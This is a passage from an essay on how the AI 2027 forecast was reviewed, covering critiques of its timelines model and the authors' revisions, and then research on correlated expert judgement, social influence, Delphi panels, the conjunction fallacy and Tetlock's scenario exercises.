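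Only a few of the 100 reviewers looked closely at the timelines model, so the total was a very misleading guide to how many people had checked it. Those few were answering a different question from titotal's. A forecaster can predict that the next doubling will take six months without adding up the series. Finding the 45-month limit required working out what the model does in the long run or feeding it an absurd input, and the team had not asked anyone to do either.

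The team had not spent much time on the model either. Lifland estimated that it took about 5% as much effort as the scenario, which the team considered more valuable. He was surprised that so much of the best criticism was about timelines. Readers suggested this was because a model that took less work probably had more mistakes to find, and because the early date was the most striking thing about AI 2027.

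Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which built the website, and had seen many of the comments on the drafts. He called the review the most intense he had come across for any big writing project, with comments from many dozens and perhaps hundreds of people. When someone asked him whether the reviewers had noticed that the starting point barely mattered, he didn't know, and to find out he would have had to search the comments on about ten versions of the text. If the team had recorded which part each comment concerned, it could have seen before publication that the timelines model had received very few comments.

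titotal got one detail of the review wrong. He wrote that some reviewers, whom he did not name, saw only bits of the text. A correction below his post pointed out that the team had sent Gary Marcus the full draft with all the background research, so it would be more accurate to say that he had read only bits of it. The team had evidently not hidden the model from a well-known sceptic. It had sent him a great deal of material, and he chose what to read.

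Kokotajlo recalled that Marcus had liked the draft. But Marcus publicly called AI 2027 a "work of fiction", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. He may well have liked the scenario without believing it.

### FutureSearch's later date

The FutureSearch forecasters disagreed with the authors by several years. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, their median for the superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. After they all allowed for factors outside the model, the medians were 2033 for FutureSearch, 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

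In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explains the difference on behalf of FutureSearch. The biggest disagreement was about how long AI would need to learn to work without tests or other automatic feedback. FutureSearch estimated 18.3 months, while the other two forecasters, Lifland and Jurkovic, averaged 4.5. Schwarz argues that if a task takes a person six months, producing training examples or checking the AI's work could take about as long. FutureSearch also allowed 11 months for AI to cope with very large codebases, while Lifland and Jurkovic allowed three. It added 14.7 months, compared with their average of 4.3, for unforeseen difficulties such as getting many AI agents to divide up a project and communicate.

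These are substantial objections to AI 2027's numbers, but FutureSearch was much less independent on the structure of the model. Schwarz writes that FutureSearch adopted AI 2027's method, which he calls clever, and roughly agreed with its forecast for RE-Bench. FutureSearch later recalled that its forecasters had listened to Kokotajlo and Lifland explain their models in Berkeley and had then produced their own adaptations. The forecasters also used AI 2027's code to test different assumptions, so a bug in it could have affected their results too. The gap estimates came from only two FutureSearch forecasters.

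The timelines forecast discloses the disagreement. A graph at the top shows all three distributions, and a table below it gives the medians. Lifland later said that this helped readers see how much depended on the choice of inputs. However, people who read only the story would not have found FutureSearch's estimate. They would have seen a footnote on the front page saying that the team disagreed somewhat about timelines and that its median dates were somewhat later than the story's. The forecast's summary also notes that every model-based forecast has 2027 among its most likely years. This is compatible with FutureSearch's median of 2032, since mode and median can differ, but it draws attention to the point on which the forecasters agreed.

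FutureSearch published *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) on its website the day AI 2027 came out. The piece argues that experiments lasting weeks or months would slow research down, and that companies might put consumer revenue ahead of using AI to build better AI. It also points out that a slower process would give governments more time to intervene. According to FutureSearch, the AI 2027 team left this last possibility aside for the sake of the narrative.

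In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus complained that there was "very little dissent acknowledged". That is too harsh on the timelines forecast, which includes a co-author's later date in its first table, but it is closer to the truth for the story, which is the part most people read.

### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal and paid him $500 under their bounty scheme. They agreed that the graph did not represent the model, withdrew the argument about release dates and promised to explain that the "exponential" case also accelerates. They also thought he might be right that RE-Bench did not belong in the model. It was partly left over from a version that predated METR's data.

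They did not accept his overall verdict. They still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility, and the chance of one by the end of that year was roughly 25 to 40% in the latest version of their model. Lifland said the chance would be above 10% even without superexponential growth, if one accepted the rest of the model. They argued that nobody could yet forecast advanced AI from data alone, because too many important factors had never been measured, and that their model was still the least bad one available. They first wrote that the criticisms would not significantly change their median, but Lifland later amended this to say that the criticisms plausibly would.

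The latest version already contained changes that another reader, Peter Johnson, had suggested or inspired after publication. According to Lifland, better modelling of diminishing returns in software research moved the median of the time horizon model back by 13 months and that of the benchmarks and gaps model by eight. Giving the 10% reduction a range, as titotal wanted, moved each median by only one month. The nanosecond test had exposed the flaw that was easiest to demonstrate, but the assumption about diminishing returns mattered much more to the forecast. However, using a range around 10% tests only that number and leaves open whether this kind of curve is right.

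The AI 2027 team's other defence was that the story depended less on the timelines model than critics supposed. As Kokotajlo and Lifland remembered it, the team first chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median, which he had based on arguments about training AI agents and on a crude forerunner of benchmarks and gaps. The team then worked on the story and the supporting research side by side for months, using the model mostly as a check. They said they would have rewritten the scenario if the model had made 2027 look implausible. Habryka thought the model mattered even less and compared it to a rough estimate in the middle of a blog post, but Kokotajlo thought this understated its role.

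Their account limits the damage to the story, but it also means that the model supported the story less than many readers believed. A check is useful only if it could have failed. With the authors' central values, the superexponential curve puts the superhuman coder before 2029 even for AI systems with almost no measured ability, so those runs were a weak test of whether such an early date made sense.

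### The revised model of December 2025

In December 2025 the team replaced both models with a single new one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports a median of 2032 for the full automation of coding, whereas the old model had given 2027 to 2028 for the superhuman coder. The team says that the shift came mainly from better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and that this changed its views more than new evidence from the intervening months did. So a reviewer with enough time and the right skills could, in principle, have prompted a good part of the correction before publication.

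Lifland had partly allowed for such problems. The old model gave him a median of December 2028, but he had pushed his own forecast back to 2030 because he suspected the model contained mistakes he didn't know about. He expects fewer simple bugs in the new model, which the team tested more thoroughly, but his own forecast is again later than the model's. Kokotajlo still intuitively expects an earlier date than the model's, but he says he mostly follows the model.

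The new median is close to the one FutureSearch published in April, but the two teams had different reasons. FutureSearch kept the old model and assumed that the remaining gaps would take longer to close, whereas the AI Futures Project now expects less help from AI before coding is fully automated. Both explanations could be partly right, and the similar dates don't show which is better.

The new model is still sensitive to the assumption that titotal attacked. When one user changed the setting so that successive doublings got no easier, the forecast for the automated coder moved to 2042. The team warns that only some of the inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

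A forecast can be accurate even if the model behind it was faulty, so none of this shows that the scenario itself was far off. The team's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts real progress at about 70 to 90% of the pace in AI 2027.

### Would peer review have helped?

The economist Tyler Cowen took titotal's critique as support for his long-held view that warnings about AI doom need traditional peer review and formal modelling. Zvi Mowshowitz called this absurd, as he regarded titotal's post as peer review. He considers traditional peer review completely broken and thinks authors improve a model faster by publishing it while it is imperfect and responding to criticism.

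Mowshowitz also thought that titotal was judging the forecast by the standards of physics. titotal had objected to people basing life decisions on what he called shoddy toy models. Mowshowitz replied that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that an explicit estimate with its reasons is more useful than an unexplained guess. He agreed that the model understated its uncertainty and that several of its parts needed work. But he thought the criticisms mainly affected how soon the events might happen and did not change the basic picture.

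A reader answered Mowshowitz with a case for journals. Before the public sees a paper, an editor who is independent of the authors chooses the reviewers, who can remain anonymous, and decides whether the authors have dealt with their comments. Most of AI 2027's audience lacked the time or expertise to examine the methodology, and people who saw many pages of supporting analysis would tend to assume it was sound. Few of them would ever come across titotal's post. Peer review would not have prevented him from writing it, since readers can still criticise a paper afterwards.

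The order of events supports this reader's view. titotal had meant to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail. He examined the model only because the scenario kept spreading, including through a YouTube video with millions of views. Forecasts get this kind of scrutiny once they are already popular, after most of their readers have formed an opinion. A less famous scenario with the same errors might never have received it.

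Habryka replied that AI 2027 had already been through a long technical discussion before its publicity campaign. He generally prefers public debate to private comments on shared documents, but thought so many people had seen the drafts that his usual objection did not apply. This may accurately describe how the scenario was reviewed, but almost none of those people had read the timelines model, so it doesn't answer the criticism of that model.

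An editor could have assigned the model to a reviewer with modelling experience and asked for a report on it. An editor could also have insisted on a full answer to objections. In June the authors left titotal's objection to the speed-up formula largely unexamined, and in December they announced a bug in that formula. An editor might have refused to publish until they had looked into the objection. But a journal reviewer might also have read the prose and skipped the code, and months of review would have been a long delay for a scenario that begins in mid-2025.

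A climate researcher said that groups publishing disaster scenarios in climate research usually put them through more outside review. The researcher proposed that experts, including people who doubt that advanced AI is near, should vouch for the rigour of such work before release or write comments to appear alongside it. The researcher was partly concerned that frightening scenarios can harm readers' mental health.

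Kokotajlo pointed to the feedback the team had already gathered. He said that Marcus and the policy writer Dean Ball, who had both expected slower progress than he did, had liked the draft. He considered AI 2027 far more rigorous than any other AI scenario, though he made no such claim about climate scenarios. He doubted that approval from sceptics would comfort anxious readers, since it would make the scenario harder to dismiss. But he thought publishing sceptics' critiques alongside a scenario was a good idea, and said the team might do some version of it in future.

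Publishing comments would have taken little effort. FutureSearch had already written its objections by the launch, and the team could have linked to them from the front page. A signed paragraph from Marcus would have shown which parts he had read and what he liked about them. But such comments would probably not have exposed the 45-month limit, because the people most likely to write them had not studied the model. To find it, the team would have needed to commission somebody to test the code. Volunteers are not always available. When a reader invited titotal to examine the December 2025 model, he answered that he was not very excited about returning to the subject but would probably take a look at some point.

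## How much evidence is the agreement of many reviewers?

A large group of reviewers can help a reader decide what to believe in two ways. If many of them agree with a claim, their agreement may be evidence that it is true. They can also look for mistakes, and one reviewer who finds a mistake can be enough to correct the text, whatever the others think. A figure of 100 reviewers could therefore mean that 100 people agreed with a claim or that 100 people checked it for mistakes.

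### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Suppose each reviewer estimates the year AI will take over a leading company's coding work. Part of each reviewer's error is personal. One has had a bad week with a coding tool, and another has just watched an impressive demonstration. These errors make some estimates too late and others too early, so they largely cancel out in an average. The rest of the error comes from what the reviewers share, such as a misleading graph they have all seen. It shifts every estimate in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it.

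The correlation between two reviewers' errors, r, measures how much they have in common. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two always make the same error. Let v be the variance of one reviewer's error, meaning its average squared size. If someone adds up n errors and squares the sum, the result contains n squares averaging v and n(n − 1) cross terms averaging rv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average estimate:

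v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of k independent estimates would have a variance of v/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges who would be as informative as the n real ones:

k = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

| Correlation of errors | 10 reviewers are worth | 100 reviewers are worth | 1,000 reviewers are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
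| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

These correlations are only illustrations. Measuring r for the reviewers of a scenario would require many forecasts from the same people on questions with known answers.

k never exceeds 1/r, however many reviewers there are. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that they "tend to be remarkably low". *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) has the same limit of 1/r for experts who give probabilities instead of estimates. In that model, any number of identical experts count as no more than one.

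Readers can't work out r, the correlation between reviewers' errors, from how much the reviewers disagree. Suppose a typical reviewer is wrong by four years and r is 0.5. The average of 100 estimates will then typically be wrong by 2.8 years, and the individual estimates will be spread around that average by about the same amount. A reader who assumed the estimates were independent would divide this spread by 10, the square root of 100, and expect the average to be wrong by only about three months.

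The formula applies to averages of estimates, and majority votes can behave differently. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers voters who all copy a common source with some probability and otherwise judge independently. If 100 voters all copy the source on a tenth of the questions, the correlation between any two of them is 0.1, and the formula counts them as about nine independent judges. That is too pessimistic for the other nine tenths of the questions, where the majority is as reliable as that of 100 independent voters, and far too optimistic for the questions on which they copy. A reader with one scenario and one list of reviewers cannot tell which kind of question the reviewers were answering.

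### When one catch is enough

For finding faults, large numbers can be more useful. If each person who reads a passage has an independent chance p of noticing a particular fault, the chance that at least one of n readers notices it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at only 2%, ten readers have an 18% chance of catching the fault and 100 readers have an 87% chance.

However, n should be the number of people who read that passage. Almost none of AI 2027's reviewers looked at the timelines write-up. If three people had read it, their chance of catching such a fault would have been 6%, however many others had read the story. The reviewers may also share a blind spot, which would make p zero for all of them. If there is a 40% chance that the fault lies in such a blind spot, the chance of catching it can't exceed 60%, no matter how many people read the passage.

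Choosing reviewers with the relevant expertise can help more than adding reviewers. Suppose only experienced modellers could notice a certain error, and each had a 30% chance of noticing it. A group of 100 reviewers that included two experienced modellers would find the error about half the time, while a group of ten experienced modellers would find it 97% of the time.

A reviewer who finds a fault may not need anyone's agreement. When titotal showed that the superexponential curve reached infinity after 45 months, any reader could check the calculation. But a reviewer who thinks 2027 is too early has given an opinion, and its weight depends on how many others share it and whether they reached it independently.

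The two uses also favour different procedures. Reviewers looking for faults benefit from seeing one another's comments, because they can then focus on passages that nobody has examined. But the comments may also influence their opinions, which makes any later agreement harder to interpret.

### Shared people and shared numbers

Any similarity between AI 2027 and CFG's scenarios may not confirm either, because the two teams consulted each other. Kokotajlo and Lifland advised CFG, and Daan Juijn of CFG reviewed AI 2027. The AI Futures Project also thanks Zershaaneh Qureshi, another of CFG's experts, for reviewing its text. CFG lists Qureshi under two organisations, one of which, Convergence Analysis, founded a study group where CFG's team and other scenario researchers regularly met to criticise each other's work.

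Three of the 15 outside experts that CFG names wrote or reviewed AI 2027. Seven of the 15 are current or former staff of three organisations: the AI Futures Project, Convergence Analysis and the Centre for International Governance Innovation. The true overlap may be larger, because CFG thanks Concordia AI for contributing several experts but names none of them, and the AI Futures Project names only the reviewers who agreed to be named.

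The two projects also share numbers. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used AI 2027's projections of computing power as its usual upper limit for the largest training run of each year. It chose initial growth rates of 2.5 to 3.5 times a year for its own scenarios after comparing them with AI 2027's rate of 3.4. The rate of 3.5 in CFG's take-off scenario is therefore not evidence for AI 2027's figure. Both teams also used the RE-Bench tasks. CFG used them to describe how far AI has automated research, and AI 2027 used them as the starting point of one timelines model. If success on RE-Bench is a poor guide to real research, both will be wrong for the same reason.

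So agreement between the two projects is weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that had never met. That doesn't mean either project is wrong or that anyone copied a conclusion. CFG also relied on a separate analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which projected that training runs of up to 10²⁹ arithmetic operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Twelve of CFG's 15 outside experts do not appear in AI 2027's acknowledgements. And despite its contact with the AI 2027 team, CFG wrote a scenario in which progress reaches a plateau.

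Some overlap is also hard to avoid in a small field. A team that refused advice from anyone connected with another AI scenario would lose some of the people who have thought most about the subject. Readers can allow for the overlap by counting a shared input, such as the computing projections, as one piece of evidence.

### Who takes part, and who keeps quiet

Even if reviewers never influenced one another, those who take part may not be typical of experts in general. Suppose half of all experts find a scenario plausible. When invited to review it, 60% of these sympathetic experts accept, but only 20% of the doubters do, because many of them think it a waste of time. Three quarters of the reviewers will then be sympathetic. If 80% of the sympathetic reviewers agree to have their names published, but only 40% of the doubters do, the published list will be 86% sympathetic. Selection alone will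 have made an even split among experts look like overwhelming support.

These percentages are invented, and real selection can favour either supporters or critics. A government official who admires a scenario may be unable to say so publicly, while a critic may be happy to be listed as having been consulted. The sceptic Dean Ball read a draft of AI 2027 but is not on the published list. His absence makes the reviewers look less varied than they were.

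Time also affects who takes part, as CFG found. Rowe and Wright (2001) note in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* that members of expert panels tend to drop out after each round of questions. The panel improves if the least able members leave, but those who leave may simply be the busiest or most impatient. Rowe and Wright think this still needs research.

Reviewers who stay may say nothing about a particular claim because they skipped the passage, felt unqualified to judge it, or decided that the authors would not listen. A reviewer's silence is stronger evidence that a passage is sound if she was likely to speak up about an error. Suppose she read the passage carefully at the authors' request and would have reported a serious error half the time. Her silence then doubles the odds that the passage contains no such error. If there was only a 1 in 20 chance that she read it, her silence raises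 those odds by less than 3%.

### What happens when reviewers hear one another

Reviewers who start with independent opinions can lose that independence when they learn what others think. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011) with 144 students in Zurich, in 12 sessions of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and estimated six quantities about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy and the number of murders in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for answers within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones.

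The members of each group answered two of the questions with no information about each other's estimates. For two more, they saw the group's average after each round, and for the remaining two they saw everyone's estimates. They could not talk to each other and gained nothing by conforming.

The students' first estimates were often far off individually but reasonable as a group. There were 198 murders, and the geometric mean of the first estimates, an average that a few huge guesses don't dominate, was 174. When the students saw the others' answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group as a whole did not become significantly more accurate. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. Enclosing it typically took about one more estimate on each side of the middle than in groups that didn't see each other's answers. Yet the students became more confident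 of their answers.

Reviewers can move closer together without improving their joint answer. The average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of their average plus the variance of their estimates, so agreement can reduce individual error just by removing the variance. Suppose one reviewer predicts that an event will happen in 2028, another predicts 2036, and it happens in 2034. Their squared errors are 36 and 4, which average 20. Their average estimate, 2032, has a squared error of 4, and the variance of their estimates is 16. If they talk and both settle on 2032, the average individual squared error falls from 20 to 4, but their joint estimate is still two years off. A policymaker would then see two experts agreeing on the wrong year instead of a range that included the right one.

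Lorenz and colleagues deliberately used a mild form of influence, without persuasion or pressure from authority. They found that the harmful effects were weaker when questions were easier and when people were more confident in their answers. But their students also could not explain their answers, and explanations are often the most useful thing a reviewer offers.

In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014), undergraduates estimated 16 quantities, discussed their reasons online for 90 seconds per question in groups of 8 to 10, and then estimated again. Discussion made the individual estimates significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. For example, the median error in estimates of London's population fell from 4.8 million to about 2.2 million. People who answered twice without discussion did not improve on any question.

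These results concern individuals' errors, while Lorenz and colleagues measured the error of the group's average. As the identity shows, individual errors can shrink through convergence alone, so the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Still, the large fall in the median error for London suggests that some people learned something useful from the others.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They concluded that the effect of social influence depends on the combination of how the first estimates are distributed and how centralised the network is, meaning how far a few people influence everyone else. Discussion among AI forecasters could therefore make their forecasts better or worse. If most of them take their dates from a few well-known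 people, the result depends largely on whether those people are more accurate than the rest.

### Delphi and "Delphi-inspired" feedback

Researchers at RAND designed the Delphi method in the 1950s to keep the benefits of discussion without the social pressure. Rowe and Wright define it by four features: experts answer anonymously, they answer the same questions over several rounds, after each round an organiser tells them what the group thought, and the final result is an average of their last answers.

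In the classical version, the experts start by saying which issues matter, and the organiser turns these into a questionnaire. After the experts give their estimates, the organiser sends them the median and the range containing the middle half of the estimates. Anyone outside that range may have to give reasons, which the others read without knowing who wrote them. The rounds continue until the answers become stable. The experts don't have to agree by then, and Rowe and Wright warn against holding more rounds to force a consensus.

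In Rowe and Wright's review of the trials, Delphi groups did better than a simple average of independent estimates in 12 studies, about the same in two and worse in two. But seven of the 12 gave only qualified support, because the advantage was either not statistically significant or limited to certain questions or people. Delphi groups beat ordinary meetings in five studies, tied in two and lost in one. An earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured group procedures.

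Much seems to depend on what the experts learn between rounds. Rowe and Wright ran an experiment in which they gave some people the group's average and others the reasons behind the estimates. Those who received reasons changed their forecasts less, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy. In one study where all the panellists started with the same information, Delphi brought no improvement, and Rowe and Wright thought none was possible. This is a serious limitation for AI forecasting if the experts have all read the same papers.

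Most of the trials used students, and many used questions whose answers could be looked up. In a 1971 study of computing staff and naval personnel, panels became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own field and less accurate on others. A 1984 study found that Delphi improved predictions of when something would happen but not of whether it would. These studies don't show how well Delphi works for superintelligence, a subject nobody has a record of forecasting successfully.

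CFG calls its feedback process "Delphi-inspired", but it doesn't describe anonymous answers or repeated estimates. It also assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios, so it had no forecasts to average. The process suited CFG's aim of finding gaps in the stories. But the trials of Delphi tested the accuracy of group estimates, so they offer no evidence about a process that didn't collect any.

### When does consensus indicate knowledge?

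Philosophers have asked more generally when an outsider may believe something because the experts agree on it. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, answers that the outsider may do so when the best explanation of the agreement is that the experts know it to be true. The outsider therefore has to rule out other explanations: that the experts were lucky, that they were all misled, for example by a shared prejudice or by evidence that pointed to the wrong conclusion, or that they agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth.

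Miller gives a real example of the last possibility. In a 1956 report by the American National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation, leading geneticists appeared to agree because they hid major disagreements about what levels of radiation were safe. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject for themselves, and believed that the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

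Miller proposes three conditions, each a matter of degree, that together make knowledge the best explanation of experts' agreement. The experts must share basic standards of evidence and ways of describing the subject, so that they are agreeing on the same thing. Their view must rest on varied lines of evidence that seem to support each other. And the group must be socially diverse.

Agreement among reviewers of an AI scenario can be weak evidence for three reasons. Two reviewers who call a scenario "plausible" may mean very different probabilities. Different lines of evidence may share assumptions. AI 2027's two timelines models, for example, both assumed that AI would speed up AI research, so a mistake there would affect both. And people from different companies and nonprofits may have learned about the subject from the same few writers.

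Diversity among reviewers offers only limited protection, because people with different biases can still make the same mistake. The philosopher Miriam Solomon, whose work Miller discusses, argues that scientific consensus has often come about in this way. In AI, an employee might expect rapid progress because it would make the company's shares more valuable, and a campaigner because it makes the cause more urgent, so they could agree and both be wrong.

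Miller uses "consensus" to mean that the members of a group have agreed, openly or tacitly, to let a claim stand as the group's position. The reviewers of AI 2027 commented as individuals, and the authors did not ask them to adopt a common view, so there was no consensus in Miller's sense to explain.

Dellsén (2021), in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, argues that a consensus with some dissenters is often stronger evidence for a layperson than unanimous agreement. He uses a probabilistic model in which scientists make mistakes and are open to social influence. If 100 experts judge independently and each is right 95% of the time, the chance that all of them give the right answer is only 0.6%, so when all 100 do agree, conformity becomes a more likely explanation. If 97% of experts accept a theory, as with human-caused global warming, the remaining 3% show that dissent is possible.

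Dellsén goes further in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, arguing that when experts disagree about some issues, outsiders have a reason to trust them on the issues where they agree. Several reviewers of AI 2027 have disagreed publicly about how fast AI will improve. If a survey found that nearly all of them believed, for example, that AI companies could not protect their models from a determined state, their disagreement about speed would make that agreement more credible.

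### Shared evidence and sceptical readers

Experts often agree because they have seen the same good evidence. Doctors who look at the same X-ray agree that a leg is broken because it is broken. This is why r measures the correlation of reviewers' errors rather than their opinions. If the reviewers are accurate, their agreement doesn't count against them. Miller similarly argues against the view that experts should reach their opinions separately, because researchers who rely on each other can divide up the work and learn more than any of them could alone.

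Agreement among reviewers who rely on the same evidence can't correct for weaknesses in that evidence. If 100 people read the same thermometer and all report 20 degrees, they have almost certainly read it correctly, but they haven't shown that the thermometer works. Similarly, 100 reviewers who found METR's trend in time horizons convincing would all have been relying on the same 11 data points. Their agreement would support the view that the trend was a reasonable reading of the data, but it could not make up for having so few data points.

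People who began with a different view are the most likely to judge independently, so it matters that Gary Marcus and Dean Ball read drafts of AI 2027. If the errors of 100 other reviewers have a correlation of 0.5, those reviewers together provide as much evidence as two independent judges. One more reviewer whose errors are equally large but unrelated to theirs would add half as much evidence as all 100 provide, if whoever combines the opinions weights his accordingly. In a plain average of 101 estimates, his would hardly count. A sceptic may also notice faults that sympathetic readers miss, because he questions assumptions they take for granted.

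Kokotajlo reports that both men liked the draft, which is some evidence that people other than believers can take it seriously. But a sceptic's praise is no evidence about the scenario's dates if he would have praised it just as much whether or not they were right.

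## Can experts tell how likely a detailed story is?

Reviewers often praise a scenario by saying it "seems plausible". They may mean that nothing in the story is impossible, that each event follows sensibly from the one before, or that the story will probably come true. A reviewer who has checked only that the events follow from one another can easily come to believe that they will happen.

### Ten likely steps

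A reviewer who checks a story line by line may find every step likely even when the whole story is unlikely, because the probabilities multiply. If each of ten steps is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For the whole story to be as likely as not, each step would need to be about 93% likely, and a reviewer who calls a step "likely" could mean 80% or 93%.

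The story may still be the best guess. If each of its ten steps can go one of two ways, there are 1,024 possible paths. If each step has an 80% chance of going as the story says, whatever happened before, the next most likely paths are those that differ from the story at one step, and each has a chance of less than 3%. A reviewer could therefore be right that no other path is more likely, even though the story has an 89% chance of being wrong somewhere.

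A near miss is much more likely than an exact match. In the same example, the chance that at most two steps go differently is about 68%, which helps explain why Kokotajlo defends a family of similar futures rather than the exact story. But in a real scenario, one failed step often changes the later ones. If nobody steals OpenBrain's model, the race with China may never become close enough to force the story's central decision.

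### The forecasters in Istanbul

Adding an event to a story can't make the story more likely, because every future in which two things both happen is also a future in which the first happens. But it can make the story seem more likely, as the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They called this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and one of their experiments tested professional forecasters.

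The participants were 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland in the same year. Both groups used a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together.

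The forecasters made the same mistake about oil. They gave a 30% fall in American consumption a probability of 0.22%, but they gave 0.36% to the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that this gap was smaller because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption will think of high prices anyway.

Each forecaster saw only one version of a question. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that nobody in the first group could therefore have taken "suspension" to mean a suspension without an invasion. The forecasters also could not notice the contradiction. Likewise, a reviewer who receives a single scenario has no shorter version to compare it with.

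The experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Those who read only about the suspension may not have thought of Poland and so guessed too low, in which case the longer version reminded the others of a real danger. All the estimates were also tiny, and the two averages were close to 0.1% and 0.5%, which are neighbouring points on the scale. Tversky and Kahneman say they designed their problems to provoke the error, so the results don't show how often people make it in ordinary work.

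Other psychologists have argued that people in some of these experiments were following the everyday meanings of words like "probable" rather than reasoning badly. Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule this out with a bet that didn't use the word. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered students $25 if the sequence they chose came up somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The shorter sequence is the better bet, because it comes up whenever the longer one does. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one, apparently because the extra green made it look more typical of the die.

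### How causes and motives make a story convincing

Tversky and Kahneman thought that stories containing a cause are especially misleading because people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely both are to happen. For example, if the Soviet Union had invaded Poland, its diplomatic relations with the United States might well have broken down. The high probability of a breakdown given an invasion raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen, even though the invasion itself was unlikely.

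Reviewers of a scenario face this problem at every step. A China specialist could truthfully say that China's leaders would order the theft of a model if they were months behind and short of chips, and a former official could truthfully say that Washington would tighten security after the theft. Both could do so without considering how likely the scenario was to reach that point.

Adding a motive has a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about a secretive businessman under police investigation and asked them to rank how likely the police were to reach various conclusions. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it above the option that he was a drug addict. When the option also said he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. In Tversky and Kahneman's experience, a motive has the most effect when it explains the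 act well, is fairly likely in itself and isn't one the reader would have thought of unprompted. Scenario authors look for such motives because they make a story feel well researched.

Stories also favour outcomes reached through a chain of likely steps over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. A plan can fail in dozens of ways and succeed in roughly one, but no single failure makes a good story. A reviewer of AI 2027 reads one detailed route to superintelligence. She would also have to weigh events that could delay it, such as a market crash or a war over Taiwan, but each is improbable and may not occur to her.

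### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Scenario consultants often advise clients to imagine many different futures as a cure for overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this on political experts by having them imagine various ways Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

According to a post on the economics site Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should. Afterward, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts had come to find each story more believable without lowering their probabilities for the others.

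LeCompte, in a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect was stronger for experts than for people judging outside their own field, for stories of change than for stories in which things stay the same, and for more detailed stories. All three conditions apply when AI specialists read a long scenario about superintelligence.

Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt their own. Foxes are usually more accurate, but foxes who specialised in the subject inflated their probabilities the most in this exercise. Hedgehogs avoided the mistake because they dismissed the stranger stories. LeCompte reports that when the experts had to face the contradiction in their numbers, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the ones they had formed during the exercise.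 The reviewers most willing to consider a scenario fairly may therefore also be the most likely to overestimate its probability.

A total of 158% is a mistake whatever happens to Canada, but the evidence that the exercises made forecasts less accurate is weaker. The experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, but LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited. Because Canada stayed together, any exercise that made people take its break-up seriously would have looked harmful, though the same exercise might have seemed to improve accuracy if Quebec had seceded.

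If players in the tabletop exercises behind AI 2027 react as Tetlock's experts did, they will leave thinking that a superhuman coder is more likely than they thought before, even though they only assumed one for the purposes of the game.

Training can improve probability judgements somewhat. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a course lasting less than an hour in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. The course improved accuracy by 6 to 11%, as measured by the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between the forecasters' probabilities and what happened. The tournament questions had answers that the organisers could score, so the gain may not carry over to a long story about unprecedented events.

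### When to trust an expert's intuition

Some experts have excellent intuitions. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can detect life-threatening infections before blood tests come back positive, though at first they can't explain how. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when such judgements deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied its successes among firefighters and other professionals. They were surprised to agree on most points, including two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

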